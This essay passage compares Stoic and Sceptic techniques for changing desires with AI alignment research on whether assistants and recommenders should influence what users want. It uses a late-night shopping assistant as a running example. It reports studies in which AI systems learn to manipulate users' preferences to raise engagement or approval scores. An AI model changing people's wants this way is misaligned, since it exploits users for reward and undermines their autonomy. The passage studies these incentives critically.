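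Origen says that Chrysippus was willing to use arguments he did not approve of, after those he thought strong. In *How the Ancient Exercises Work*, also in the Gifford Archives, Sorabji notes that the Stoics permitted falsehoods in restricted circumstances. A Stoic could hide an unpleasant treatment from a patient who might avoid it, and Epictetus said that the indifference of external things would be worth believing in even if it were false. Nussbaum contrasts Epicurean teachers, who valued arguments for their effects, with Stoic teachers, who respected the pupil's reason. This contrast seems too sharp, because the Stoics sometimes withheld the truth from pupils, even though they had a better theory of why pupils must judge for themselves.

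### The exercises

Accepting an argument in the classroom doesn't prepare a person for the impressions they meet outside it, so Epictetus, a former slave who taught in the Greek city of Nicopolis, gave his students exercises. Most of them depend on separating what is up to us from what is not. He counted judgements, desires and the will in general as up to us, and excluded possessions, reputation and even the body. Sorabji thinks excluding the body was Epictetus's own innovation, and connects it with his experience of slavery.

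In one exercise the student goes out at dawn and questions whatever she sees. If she sees a beautiful man, she asks whether his beauty is subject to her will. It isn't, so she dismisses it as nothing to her. She does the same when she meets a consul, or a father mourning his child. Epictetus thought that anyone who practised this all day would get results, but he complained that his students gaped at every appearance, and that if they woke up at all, it was only a little and only in class.

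Beginners also had to stop desiring for a while. In the second chapter of his *Handbook*, Epictetus tells them that if they desire things that are not up to them, they are bound to be disappointed, while the things worth desiring are still beyond them. By desire he means wanting something as a good. A beginner could still go for a walk or eat dinner, but was supposed to pursue such things lightly. At a meal, she should not desire a dish before it reaches her.

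A Stoic should also want things with a reservation, such as "if Zeus wills" or "if nothing prevents it". Sorabji explains how this might protect her from frustration. If she hopes to stay well, she wants both to avoid illness and for Zeus's will to be done. If she falls ill, she cannot have both, but she still has the second, which she wanted from the start. This works for someone who believes that a wise god arranges events. Without that belief, she has only "if nothing prevents it", which reminds her that she may be disappointed but gives her nothing to want instead.

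Seneca reviewed his day at bedtime, a habit he took from the Pythagoreans, and asked himself whether his reactions had been right or wrong. Some exercises were severe. Epictetus told people to remind themselves, while kissing their children, that the children would die, and many readers have wondered whether a person who succeeds at this has lost something.

In *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self*, another chapter in the Gifford Archives, Sorabji observes that Epicurus recommended responding to a sudden emotion by turning one's attention to something pleasant, such as a good memory, while the Stoics recommended changing the belief behind it. Cicero tried distraction after his daughter died and found it impossible. The Stoics also rehearsed misfortunes in advance, which Epicurus thought only made people suffer from evils that might never happen.

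Sorabji's most striking modern case is Admiral Stockdale, an American who had studied Epictetus and was held prisoner in Vietnam for eight years. Under torture, the prisoners gave away more than their names and numbers, and they were so ashamed that their captors could press them to denounce the war on television. Stockdale relieved their shame by persuading them that keeping silent under torture had not been in their power. But he also got them to defy their captors again, and Sorabji thinks that having something to do probably helped. The case suggests that changing a judgement can change a powerful feeling, but it doesn't show how much the new judgement contributed.

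Sorabji also says this therapy is limited to situations, such as losing a job or missing a plane, and how a person sees them. The Stoics who followed Chrysippus did not try to treat moods or troubles that go back to childhood.

### What the assistant would ask the woman who shops at night

This example extrapolates from the Stoic view to a shopping app. At eleven at night, a woman has a green coat in her basket. Her AI assistant asks what she thinks the coat will do for her. She says she'll look like someone who has her life in order. It asks whether the last coat did that. "For about a day," she says, but this one is nicer. Without arguing, the assistant asks whether she has to have the coat tonight, even if it is as nice as she thinks. She says the sale ends at midnight. "And if you miss it?" She decides she would be cross until breakfast, and takes the coat out of the basket.

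The first two questions test her judgement that the coat would be good for her, and the other two test her judgement that she should go after it now. If she had said that beautiful things are what make life worth living, the assistant could have followed Chrysippus and left that belief unchallenged, then asked how much pleasure she gets from clothes she never wears.

She could also use the exercises. For a month she might buy only what is on a list she wrote in the daytime, a mild version of Epictetus's rule for beginners. She might want the coat on condition that it is still there on Saturday. At bedtime she could review what she bought and why. The assistant could list the purchases, but she should judge them herself, because the exercise is practice in judging.

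Even if the assistant only asks questions, her answers may not really be her own. "Did the last coat do that?" is a leading question, and a salesman can ask leading questions too, such as whether she deserves something nice after the week she's had. A better check is whether the assistant would ask the same questions about a coat that earns the assistant's maker a commission and one that doesn't. It also matters whether the assistant accepts an answer it wasn't steering her towards.

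A more serious worry is that the theory suits the maker. If every desire depends on the user's assent, a company can claim that it only showed her a coat and the rest was up to her. The Stoic reply is that the company's conduct is up to the company. Justice is a virtue, and a designer who sets out to exploit people's weak moments acts unjustly whether or not they give in. This answers the question of blame well but gives the woman little practical help. An Epicurean would change her surroundings and enlist her friends, while Epictetus's exercises mostly leave her alone with the app and train her to resist it. If she shops because she feels low every evening, those exercises may not address the right problem.

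### Stoic machines and Stoic users

Two projects have brought Stoicism into AI research, but neither is about changing what users want. In *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, Murray (2017) proposed that the AI should be Stoic. He argued that developers should judge it by its internal states, not by outcomes it can't control, and should build in counterparts of the four Stoic virtues. Temperance, for instance, would mean that an AI rarely just maximises a reward, and works under limits on its effects on the world. Murray mentions that a system able to simulate emotions might calm or manipulate a person, but his aim is to improve the AI's character.

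In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, to talk like Stoics. They took passages from Seneca's letters and Epictetus's works and had a larger model write questions that each passage could answer. The small models then answered the same questions, and the researchers used their replies as examples of bad answers. The training made the authentic passages more likely and the models' own replies less likely. Researchers call this preference optimisation, but the preferences are between two texts and are not a user's wants.

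Khan and colleagues made training sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples and tested the models on 100 open-ended questions about modern life. Three leading AI models marked every answer three times on eight criteria, for a maximum of 40 points. Qwen averaged 27.79 when it was only instructed to be a Stoic philosopher. Its best score after training on 300 examples was 30.92, but it scored 32.24 without training when its instructions included a few sample answers. Llama was weaker, but training raised its score from 17.65 to 25.13.

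The models did well on rational self-control and Stoic vocabulary, where the trained versions of Qwen often scored above 4.5 out of 5. No model reached 2.2 on duty to other people. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a knowledge gap in small models. The questions may also have contributed, since a question about managing screen time gives little reason to bring up universal justice. Still, an assistant that covered Stoic self-control but not duty to others would tell the woman to master her judgements and never mention what the app's designers owe her.

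The study measures style and doctrine, and even there Khan and colleagues say that certifying faithfulness to Stoicism would take human experts. One trained version of Llama dismissed the question about screen time as trivial. Another supported its Stoic advice by citing Lucretius, who was an Epicurean. No users read the answers during the experiment, and nobody measured whether anyone's desires changed. Even an excellent Stoic speech would only give its listener a new impression, which she would still have to assent to. Most of the sample answers also tell the user what to think, whereas Epictetus sent his students out to ask the questions themselves.

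## The Sceptic view, that a desire loosens when the arguments are balanced

Epicurean and Stoic teachers both wanted to replace the pupil's false judgements about what is good with true ones. Sextus Empiricus thought she would be calmer with no such judgements at all. For every argument that something is good, he looked for an equally convincing argument that it isn't, until the pupil could not tell which was right. She might still want the thing, but less intensely.

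Sextus Empiricus set out the Sceptic method in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, and Mary Mills Patrick translated its first book in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*. Sextus begins by dividing philosophers according to how their search for truth has gone. He calls the Aristotelians, Epicureans and Stoics Dogmatists because they think they have found it. Some members of Plato's Academy say that nobody can find it, and the Sceptics are still looking. The Sceptics have no doctrines to teach, so Sextus describes Scepticism as an ability.

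### From opposed arguments to tranquillity

The Sceptic has an ability to set appearances and arguments against each other. For example, a tower looks round from a distance and square from nearby. If someone argues from the order of the heavens that providence governs the world, the Sceptic replies that good people often suffer while bad people prosper. Two arguments have equal strength when neither seems more trustworthy than the other. The pupil then suspends judgement, neither affirming nor denying the conclusion.

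A Sceptic has to work to suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that a person who has never thought about a question hasn't suspended judgement about it. Someone who rejects a bad argument for pursuing fame hasn't suspended judgement either, because she hasn't yet considered any argument against pursuing it.

Sextus says that tranquillity follows the suspension of judgement as if by chance. Contradictions troubled the people who became Sceptics, and they hoped to find peace by settling what was true. They failed, stopped judging, and found that they were calm. Sextus compares them with the painter Apelles, who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right. Apelles gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, and it left a mark that looked just like foam.

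Sextus also says that tranquillity follows suspension as a shadow follows a body, which suggests a more reliable connection than Apelles' lucky throw of the sponge. *The Pyrrhonist's ἀταραξία and φιλανθρωπία* (Machuca 2006) treats both images as reports of what Sceptics have experienced so far, since Sextus suspended judgement about causes too. This makes Sextus consistent, but he can then tell a patient only that other people have felt better after the treatment, and that she should try it and see.

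Some scholars doubt that a Sceptic would feel better once the arguments were balanced. Myles Burnyeat argued that she could relax only if she was satisfied that no answer was coming, yet Sceptics claim to be still looking for one. Gisela Striker thought that peace of mind requires thinking that one has, or can easily get, all the goods one needs, and a person with no beliefs about goods can't think that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Sextus may have promised relief only from the worry of an unanswered question. That reading seems too modest, because he also explains how opinions about good and bad make life harder for people who have never studied philosophy.

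### The opinion added to the want

Sextus admits that a Sceptic still gets cold and thirsty. But he says the Sceptic suffers only from the cold, while other people also suffer from their opinion that being cold is bad by nature. The Sceptic therefore aims at tranquillity in matters of opinion, and at moderate feelings about the things he can't avoid.

Sextus reasons in the same way about things people pursue. A man who thinks wealth is good by nature feels tormented while he is poor, and chases money. If he gets it, he is wildly elated and then afraid of losing it. In *Against the Ethicists*, a longer treatment of the same subject, Sextus adds that the man will envy others who have money, because he values being the only one who has it. Someone who suspends judgement about wealth may still earn a living, but he doesn't pursue money eagerly.

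Sextus used this argument against the other schools. A teacher who tells a student that money is worthless and that something else is the real good has only changed what disturbs him, since the student will pursue the new object just as intensely. He may even be worse off, because he thinks it more valuable than the old one. The Stoics could answer that virtue is up to him, so he needn't fear that bad luck will take it away. But by their own account almost nobody has virtue, and lacking it can hurt, as it did Alcibiades.

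The argument is less convincing about what ordinary people believe. Something good by nature would be good for everyone in all circumstances, and few people believe this about the things they want. A shopper can be desperate for a coat while admitting that it's a matter of taste. Sextus would have to say either that she doesn't mean what she admits, or that her desperation is more like thirst, which suspending judgement won't remove.

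In parts of *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus goes further and says that people find peace by accepting that nothing is good or bad by nature. That sounds like a doctrine, and Richard Bett thinks Sextus is defending a different kind of Scepticism there. Machuca suggests that Sextus was only offering an argument to balance the common opinion. If Machuca is right, a pupil who became convinced that nothing is really good would need treatment for that conviction as well.

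### How a Sceptic still acts

Opponents objected that a person who suspended judgement about everything couldn't act at all. Sextus replied that the Sceptic acts on how things appear, with guidance from four sources. By nature she can perceive and think. Her feelings move her to act, as when hunger leads her to eat. Laws and customs lead her to treat piety as good in daily life. She also uses skills she has learned, such as medicine. She follows this guidance without asserting that it is correct.

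Scholars disagree about how much belief this leaves her. Michael Frede argued in 1979 that a Sceptic keeps many ordinary beliefs, such as that the library closes at six, and gives up only those that rest on philosophical or scientific reasoning. Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes argued that she has no beliefs, and merely acknowledges that the library appears to close at six. Gail Fine and Casey Perin think that this acknowledgement is itself a belief, about how things appear to her. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Nussbaum sides with Burnyeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason for preferring Frede. Sextus says that Sceptics assent to what appearances force on them, and he took the word "assent" from the Stoics, who used it to mean belief.

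Anyone who wanted to use the method on a patient would need to choose between Frede's and Burnyeat's readings. On Frede's reading, the patient can keep believing that wool is warm and that her sister loves her, and gives up only her theories about what makes a life good. On Burnyeat's, the full treatment would also remove her belief about her sister, which is far more than she asked for. Bernard Williams, in his London Review of Books essay, remarks that Nussbaum's Sceptics treat their pupil for her mere desire to know anything at all.

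### Arguments in different strengths

In the last chapter of the *Outlines*, Sextus describes how the Sceptic treats other people. *Argumentative Persuasiveness in Ancient Pyrrhonism* (Machuca 2009) translates the chapter in full. The Sceptic loves humanity and wants to cure the Dogmatists of conceit and rashness, as far as he can. Just as doctors give strong remedies to the very ill and mild ones to the slightly ill, he uses weighty arguments on severe cases and weaker ones on patients who are easy to cure. He chooses the weaker arguments on purpose, because they are often enough.

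Victor Brochard thought Sextus was being ironic in this chapter, and Benson Mates thought a later writer had added it, although all the manuscripts contain it. If we take the chapter at face value, Sextus chose arguments for their effect on the patient, since he mentions no other quality they need.

Barnes defended the Sceptic with a comparison to geometry. Proving a theorem requires true premises and valid steps, and proving it to a particular pupil also requires premises he accepts and steps he can follow. Barnes concluded that the Sceptic's arguments must both be good and seem good to the patient. Machuca objects that a Sceptic can't vouch for his premises, because he suspends judgement about whether they are true. The Sceptic uses a premise because the patient already accepts it.

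Machuca's reading allows a better defence. The Sceptic isn't deceiving anyone, because he has no view on whether his weak arguments are false or invalid. Philodemus couldn't use this defence, because he compared angry men to vengeful gods he didn't believe in. The Sceptic also doesn't need the patient to accept his conclusion. If she is too sure that money is good, an argument that it is bad only has to offset her excess confidence, and a weak argument is enough if that excess is small.

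But on this defence the Sceptic matches the strength of his arguments to the patient's confidence, not to the quality of her reasons. A woman who is certain because she has checked carefully looks like a severe case, so he would give her his strongest arguments. He couldn't make an exception for her without judging that she was right. Every therapist has to decide how far to put effectiveness before truth, but Sextus has unusually little basis for setting a limit.

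### The coat, argued both ways

Sextus wrote for philosophers and other specialists, and Donald Morrison doubts Sextus's method would do much for anyone else. Machuca thinks a Sceptic could adapt the arguments to ordinary people. Applying them to the woman who shops at night is a further extrapolation.

Suppose she tells her assistant that a person ought to have a well-cut green coat, because people respect someone who dresses well. A Sceptical assistant would look for equally convincing reasons against this. It might ask what her colleagues wore on Tuesday. If she can't remember, she has some reason to doubt that they would notice her coat. It might also ask her to compare the coat in the photograph with how her last coat looked in her hall mirror, or how much she wanted that last coat in September with how she feels about it now.

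The assistant would stop once she no longer felt sure either way. It wouldn't tell her that the coat was worthless. It also wouldn't tell her that saving money is what really matters, since she might then lie awake over her bank balance. If she decided that caring about clothes is shallow and she ought to despise herself for it, the assistant would start arguing for the coat, which no Epicurean or Stoic would do.

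People can already ask a chat assistant for the arguments on both sides, but a Sceptic would use them differently. Suppose a shopper wants a coat that costs a week's wages, isn't waterproof and is much like two she already owns. A fair summary would show that the case against buying it is stronger. A Sceptic would keep looking for arguments in favour until the two sides seemed equal. Researchers can measure whether a model's advice favours one side, but in this case balanced advice would be misleading.

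So she is better off with the fair summary when deciding about one purchase. The Sceptical method is more useful for the opinion behind the purchase, that being well dressed makes a life go better. Thoughtful people disagree about that and probably always will.

Balancing the arguments about a single coat could also make things worse, because a shopper who can't decide may keep returning to the page. The calm Sextus describes belongs to someone who no longer thinks the answer matters much.

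### Falling back on custom

Even if the treatment works and she no longer has an opinion about whether clothes make a life better, custom would still guide her, and sellers may have shaped that custom. Perhaps everyone she knows buys a coat in the November sales because shops have spent years encouraging them to. Patrick made a similar complaint about politics in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*. The Sceptics lived by law and custom for the sake of peace, which Patrick called "a death-blow to all reform".

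Marchand (2014), in *Sextus Empiricus*, replies that Sextus was explaining how people can act without settled beliefs, not telling them to conform. Customs also conflict, and the Sceptics collected examples of such conflicts. Sextus notes that his own people thought tattoos shameful, while many Egyptians and Sarmatians tattooed their babies. The woman's grandmother may have worn and mended one coat for twenty years. A Sceptic can set that custom against the November sales, so that buying a new coat no longer seems simply what people do.

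Sextus can add that a Sceptic follows custom without any strong inclination. She might buy a coat in the sales, but she wouldn't feel that she had failed if she missed them. This reply works well for anxiety about status but less well for habit. On Barnes's reading, hunger is enough to send a Sceptic to food without any belief about food. A seller might likewise get a tired woman with a phone in her hand to buy something without her believing anything about it.

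The Sceptic also can't say that a custom invented by sellers is worse than one the woman learned from her grandmother. An Epicurean could say that the sellers' custom serves no natural need. Machuca argues that even the Sceptic's love of humanity comes from his upbringing and from medical tradition, so a Sceptic raised in a more individualistic society might not have it. Similarly, a Sceptical assistant would help the woman only because its maker had trained it to. If the maker came to prefer the commission, nothing in Scepticism would show that this was wrong.

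### Who chooses the arguments

Whether the two sides seem equal depends on which reasons the woman sees. An assistant's maker could make almost any purchase look evenly balanced by pairing strong reasons to buy with weak reasons not to, and by leaving out the commission. This is harder to detect when a healer uses graded arguments, because the healer already chooses arguments for their effect.

Sextus had a reply for arguments he couldn't refute. He says that a school's argument already existed in nature before the school's founder was born, though nobody had seen it, and that its refutation may also exist now, unseen. The woman therefore needn't buy the coat just because tonight's reasons seem good and she can't answer them. Because this reply works against any argument, however strong, it would protect her from a clever salesman but would also let a smoker dismiss the evidence about lung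 cancer.

Sextus does better when he attacks Dogmatists who appoint themselves judges. He says they can't decide the disagreement because they are parties to it. A company that earns a commission on the coat is a party to the question of whether she should buy it, so by this principle she shouldn't rely on the company's idea of a balanced answer. But Sextus would say the same about her grandmother or a consumer group, and she has to get her information from someone.

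The most promising reply relies on his description of Scepticism as an ability. A pupil who has learned to construct opposing arguments can look for whatever the assistant left out, including who profits from the sale. The assistant could help her practise by asking her to argue against its suggestions before it offered its own counterarguments. She would be slower at this than the assistant, and she might not bother at eleven at night.

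## The view that AI should have no incentive to change what people want

The three ancient schools all tried to change their pupils' desires, though they disagreed about how. Many alignment researchers think an AI system should have nothing to gain by changing what people want. They worry about training that rewards a system for changing a person, because the system will then tend towards whatever change raises its score, by whatever means work. Their view still allows people's wants to change, and allows an AI to affect them.

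### How the argument began

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) attributes an early version of the argument to Stuart Russell in 2019. A system that recommends content can do well by catering to its users' tastes, but also by making those tastes more predictable.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a system can learn the second method by accident. They had simple programs predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable later, and therefore easier to predict. With ordinary training, the programs learned to guess zero. When the researchers trained several copies side by side and kept replacing the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs sometimes learned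 to guess above 0.5 instead, even though the scoring was the same.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguished having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve them would resist even changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and the researchers did not want to prevent those changes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the problem in a simulation. A recommender that planned many steps ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next step, because it moved the simulated users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. The items these users ended up choosing were worth almost nothing by their original tastes (−0.08). Another recommender, which lost points for straying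 from those tastes or from the way they would have drifted under random recommendations, scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by the original tastes. The researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulation would raise engagement, so the results don't show how often it would do so with real people.

Farquhar and colleagues explain why designers should remove the incentive rather than just write a better reward function. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. With this approach, nobody has to take on the unwelcome job of specifying which preferences users should have.

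Their method scores each action as though the delicate thing had stayed as it was, or had developed as it would have anyway. In their example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long one is worth 1, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The corrected agent scores every plan as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person happens to fall in, it takes the short path. A shopping assistant built like this would get no credit for selling a coat that someone wanted only because of its suggestions.

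This method removes the AI's incentive to change what people want, but the AI can still change it. In Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender, users grew to like whatever they saw, so their tastes still drifted, even a little when the recommendations were random. The method makes people safe only if influence without an incentive behind it is mostly harmless, which is hard to prove.

### A model of a person who changes

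Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and asked what an AI should then aim for.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set S of states the world can be in, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

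A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step from state s to state s′ by action a can get different scores depending on the person's cognitive state. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

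The term "cognitive state" covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods that learn reward functions from people can't reliably separate them. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should ideally not count as a change of reward. This distinction matters for the ancient schools because they changed desires by changing beliefs. With current methods, correcting a shopper's belief that people will notice her coat would probably count as influencing her wants. It might not count at all if a system could tell a change of belief from a change of reward.

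A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person. The natural reward evolution, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀), is the probability distribution over how her cognitive states θ would develop under π₀, the policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences her if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences her. This definition is broader than Farquhar and colleagues' because it includes influence that is only a side effect of scoring well.

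### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose Bob scores each step according to what he wants at that step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at all H steps, he gives the first step −100 points and each of the other H − 1 steps 100, for a total of 100(H − 2). That is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, converting Bob scores higher from the third step on. In a second example with the same structure, Carroll and colleagues have the unconverted person give inaction 10 points a step. Inaction then scores 30 points over three steps, which is still less than conversion.

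The case is normatively ambiguous because the natural Bob thinks the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the converted Bob thinks it always should, even if he stops believing them.

Even if the numbers are right, we can conclude from them that Bob is better off converted only if a point means the same to both Bobs and we can add their points together. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If the natural Bob stated his objection more strongly, in proportion to the number of steps ahead, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep raising them without end.

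### Eight ways of keeping score

Designers therefore have to decide which version's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several fail on another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his AI encouraged him, he would become a poet and dislike it, scoring each step of his new life at −10.

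| Objective | How it keeps score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step scores that step | The AI converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end scores every step | The AI converts Bob even with a single step, since his earlier self has no say |
| Initial reward | The person at the start scores every step | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one; it also makes Derek a miserable poet |
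| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI scores each step | The AI can't help her improve on that person, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but the AI must leave her natural evolution unchanged | It rules out good influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present person scores the present step, and later steps don't count | The AI chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
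| Privileged reward | One version of her, whom the designers pick, scores every step | Somebody has to pick, and the AI can still move her away from that version, as with Derek |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version scores the whole course, and none may rate it below inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Some existing systems roughly match these objectives. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. The usual way of training chat assistants on human ratings is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a related experiment in which training a model to win users' approval led it to manipulate some of them.

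Initial reward can work against a person's interests, though it may look safest because an AI that serves only the person as she was has no obvious reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted at the start. He endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking then, so the chatbot encourages them, even though he would have come to question them later.

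### Longer and shorter horizons

Changing how far ahead the system plans may not solve the problem, because under real-time reward, planning further ahead can strengthen the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two cognitive states, where each action's outcome is certain and a person who has changed can't change back. In these cases, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than the best average without it.

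This is because changing someone brings a one-time loss but a repeated gain. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but similar arithmetic applies. If the first showing lost a million points instead of 100, and inaction earned 10 a step, converting him would still give a higher total after about 11,000 steps. If a system plans far enough ahead, the repeated gain will outweigh the original Bob's objection, however strong it is.

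Planning only one step ahead can also serve users badly. In another example, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait scores better at first but leaves her disillusioned, so she gets less out of whatever she sees next. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can take that later loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender find ways to addict its users.

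There may be no safe direction in which to adjust the horizon. In one case Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and no longer worthwhile at sixteen.

### Bob as a convert to philosophy

Suppose Bob's natural state is "untreated" and his influenced state is "converted to philosophy". While untreated, he wants a political career and scores each philosophy lesson at −100. One lesson converts him, and he then scores every lesson at +100, including any he would receive while untreated. If the lessons stop, he goes back to wanting a political career. The numbers and transitions are the same as before. An Epicurean would call the first story corruption and the second a cure, but a rule based only on the formal structure has to treat them alike.

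Carroll and colleagues don't discuss ancient philosophy, but they make the same point with a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but is glad of once she is energised. They conclude that even if there is one right way for the AI to behave, the structure of the situation may not be enough to identify it.

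The stories may look alike only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are incomplete but doubt that a designer could collect everything relevant from real people. A Stoic would object more specifically that the model goes straight from the AI's action to the changed man and leaves out his assent. Designers could add it, for example by distinguishing a change he agreed to after hearing both sides from one he drifted into. They would still have to decide, without help from the scores, that the first kind was better.

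The converted Bob is grateful too, so a convert's gratitude is poor evidence that his conversion was good for him. For the same reason, the untreated man's objection does little to show that philosophy would be bad for him.

### A veto for every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective in the table as a way to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version thinks it at least as good as inaction, π₀. This means that EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ, where EU_θ is the expected total of the scores that version θ would give. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one to which no other is better for one version without being worse for another. The AI may still change the person if all the versions approve.

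The untreated politician scores three days of inaction at 30. A single lesson would reduce that to −80, so he vetoes the lesson. The philosopher he might become scores three days of lessons at 300 and three days without them at −300, but that gain can't override the politician's veto.

Most ancient therapy would fail this test. Philodemus's angry men, who saw nothing wrong with themselves, would have vetoed his frightening images. Even the case of Alcibiades, who begged Socrates to make him virtuous, could fail, because the test gives a veto to every cognitive state in Θ, which includes every state that some policy could bring about. If flattery could have made Alcibiades delighted with himself as he was, that delighted Alcibiades would also have a veto.

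The same goes for the woman who shops at night, even though she asked for help. If her assistant were able to turn her into an enthusiastic coat collector, that version of her could veto the treatment. Designers could exclude versions of her that only manipulation would produce, but they would first have to define manipulation, and the rule was meant to spare them such judgements.

The rule can also allow too much. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule allows this, because every version of him prefers that result to what happens if the AI does nothing. But he used to score his situation at −1, and now, anxious and still missing his target, he scores it at −5. Carroll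 and colleagues list this outcome as hard to assess. Philodemus might have accepted it, since he also frightened people for their own good.

### Caution and the meaning of doing nothing

This much caution is easier to defend for an AI than for a human teacher. People who have been successfully converted approve of the change, so a system that could rely on later approval would be free to convert anyone it could. Carroll and colleagues also assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI knows every version of the person perfectly. A real system has to estimate them from evidence such as clicks and ratings, and its maker may profit more from some changes than from others. If the system may change people whenever this would benefit them, a maker who earns a commission on coats has a reason to conclude that more coats would benefit them. People can still change through friends, books and arguments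 if the AI holds back. If an AI can do nothing that every version of its users would accept, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

But the same caution denies people help they want. People go to therapists to change, and Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main attraction of therapy chatbots and educational assistants.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up this complaint in *Constructive Alignment*, where they expect that Carroll and colleagues' rule would often recommend inaction in practice. It does so for Bob, Derek, Diana and the clickbait reader, though not in the water example. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so designers should govern it, using people's meta-preferences as constraints. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes the related argument that when people's moral judgements shift over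 time, designers need to know why before they decide whether an AI should follow the new ones. If the person has thought the matter through, the later judgement should normally count.

What counts as inaction is also unclear, because a recommender has to recommend something. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as the closest equivalent to having no recommender. In the clickbait example, they treated showing the news as inaction and admitted this was somewhat arbitrary.

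For the woman who shops at night, inaction might mean that her assistant stays silent when she asks for help. Her wants would keep changing anyway, largely because a shopping app has shown her the same coat forty times. By the definitions above, this change is the natural evolution of her preferences. Hellenistic teachers blamed the surrounding culture for many harmful desires, so they would see this baseline as part of the illness.

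A defender of the baseline can answer that it measures only what the assistant adds and doesn't assume the result without the assistant is good. That seems a reasonable way to work out what the assistant's maker is responsible for. It is a weaker reason for refusing to help her, because she has asked for help and the shops will keep trying to influence what she wants either way.

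## The view that some ways of changing wants are legitimate

Some researchers think AI systems will change what people want, regardless of what their designers intend. These researchers would judge each change by how it came about and whether the person wished to change in that way.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and that some systems are useful only because they do. Software that picks a pupil's next maths exercise, for example, is supposed to change what she believes about maths. A rule against all deliberate influence would forbid it, even if she had asked for help. Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, wants designers to avoid blocking legitimate changes as well as causing illegitimate ones.

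### Permission to change someone

Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They don't formally define "permissible", but they say people have good reason to want influences on their preferences to be non-manipulative, to serve their interests and to help them towards their own goals. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influence because it prevents people from understanding why they have their preferences. By that standard, learning and deliberate work on one's character are acceptable, but induced addiction isn't.

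A change can also be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would welcome a recommender that gradually got him to like them, but one penalised for shifting his tastes would leave him as he was. They conclude that designers can't tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones from their causes alone, and must also learn the user's meta-preferences.

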